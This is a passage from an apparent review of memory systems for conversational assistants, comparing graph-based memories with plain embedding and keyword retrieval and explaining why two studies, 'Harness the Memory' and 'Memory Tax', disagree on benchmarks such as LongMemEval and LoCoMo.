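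In cases from He and colleagues, MAGMA, a graph memory, handled one request to forget very well and another badly, which suggests why the question alone is a poor guide to whether structure helps. In the first case, a user asked the assistant to forget an interest in science documentaries. MAGMA stored that the user did not want them recommended, and the assistant suggested the comedy *Ted Lasso*. Plain retrieval found the request next to an old recommendation, and the assistant suggested the science documentary *Cosmos*. In the second case, a user asked the assistant to forget a collection of antique maps. MAGMA's record of the request restated the fact it was meant to remove, and the assistant recommended maps to go with the collection.

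Questions about dates also produced one success and one failure. SimpleMem, which attaches dates to the facts it extracts, correctly answered that a user had mended a fence before trimming the goats' hooves, while plain retrieval got the order wrong. But SimpleMem misdated a sighting of goldfinches by a week because it had separated the sighting from the walk on which it happened. A selector that sent every question about dates to SimpleMem would get the first question right and the second wrong.

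### Why two careful comparisons disagree about graphs

Huang and colleagues found that an entity graph did much better than plain retrieval on conversations, but *Memory Tax*, by He and colleagues, found that graph memories mostly did worse than plain retrieval. Both teams ran every system themselves and used a language model to judge the answers.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of plain retrieval. *Harness the Memory* uses embedding search or keyword search alone, while *Memory Tax* combines the two and adds a reranker. On LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, HippoRAG 2 barely beat that combination but led embedding search alone by 5.6 points. The graph in *Harness the Memory* led embedding search by 7.9 points on the same test with Qwen3-32B. The two papers therefore nearly agree on LongMemEval when the baseline is embedding search alone.

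The results differ on the other two tests in *Memory Tax*, where HippoRAG 2 scored about a point below even embedding search alone, again with Qwen3.6-27B. MAGMA was 4.4 points behind it on LongMemEval.

The graph method in *Harness the Memory*, LightRAG, also retrieved more text than embedding search, about 3,000 tokens per question on LoCoMo against about 450. In the mode that Huang and colleagues used, LightRAG searches the original text by embedding as well as following the graph, so they compared embedding search with and without a graph. They say that they kept each method's usual settings and did not match the amount of text. A study by He and colleagues did match it, as a share of each store, and found that the amount retrieved can matter as much as the design. A-Mem's score on LongMemEval rose from 73 to 84 percent with 15 records instead of five, and PlugMem's rose from 63.6 to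 75.8 percent with 15 instead of 30.

Two other measurements in *Harness the Memory* favour embedding search. With Qwen3-32B on LoCoMo, embedding search found 70 percent of the messages that contain the answers, while the graph found 46 percent. Embedding search also had a higher F1, 40.8 against 32.9. The graph's written descriptions may hold the same facts without counting as the original messages, and longer answers get a lower F1 even when they are right. Either would reconcile these figures with the graph's higher graded accuracy, but nobody has checked.

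The table lists the differences between the two studies. The scores in the last column come from *Memory Tax*, on LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B.

| Difference | Huang and colleagues | He and colleagues | Tested or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Embeddings or keywords alone | Both, with a reranker | Tested: the combination adds 5.0 points |
| Search rounds | One | One or two | Tested for plain retrieval: a second round adds 3.8 points |
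| Text retrieved | Each method's usual amount | Similar share of each store | Partly tested: HippoRAG 2 gains 10.0 points from doubling its records, but nobody gave embedding search the graph's allowance |
| Embedding model | text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Tested for plain retrieval only: five models score between 74.6 and 78.2 |
| Graph system | LightRAG | HippoRAG 2, PlugMem, MAGMA | Conjecture: no test runs all four, though the last three differ by up to 10 points |
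| Model that builds the memory | GPT-4o-mini throughout | The answering model, with other pairings as a check | Tested in *Memory Tax*, where it moves many scores noticeably, but not for LightRAG |

The choice of graph system may matter more than the table can show. Omri and colleagues, whose cost measurements appeared earlier, seem to have used the same long version of LongMemEval, also with Qwen3-32B. Their keyword search scored 47.0 percent, close to the 49.7 in *Harness the Memory*, so the two set-ups look comparable. But their graph systems, GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2, scored only 46.0 and 44.3, while LightRAG scored 62.7 in *Harness the Memory*. LightRAG may be better suited to long histories, or it may have benefited from retrieving more text or from using GPT-4o-mini for extraction.

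The answering model is a less likely cause. In *Harness the Memory*, LightRAG beat embedding search on both conversation tests with all three models. In *Memory Tax*, HippoRAG 2 did worse than two-round retrieval on all three tests with all three models. However, the two studies share no models, and none of the six is among the strongest now on sale.

The comparison may change again with a much stronger model. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026), a separate paper with nearly the same title, tested one LoCoMo conversation of 419 turns with 152 questions. Mem0 beat giving the model the whole conversation only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three models. With Claude Opus 5.5, a coding agent called Pi, which searches the raw history with its own tools, answered 99 percent correctly for less than half the cost of the full conversation. Some of Pi's lead came from photo captions that only the coding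 agents could read, and on the 88 questions that did not involve photos, Pi and the full conversation were one answer apart. Peng also found that a stronger model reading the memory could not make up for what a weaker model had left out when writing it. The study included Zep's entity graph, but it ran each combination only once, on a single conversation.

The missing experiment is a small comparison of LightRAG with a combined keyword and embedding search on the conversations that both teams used, with the same reranker, amount of text and models for each method.
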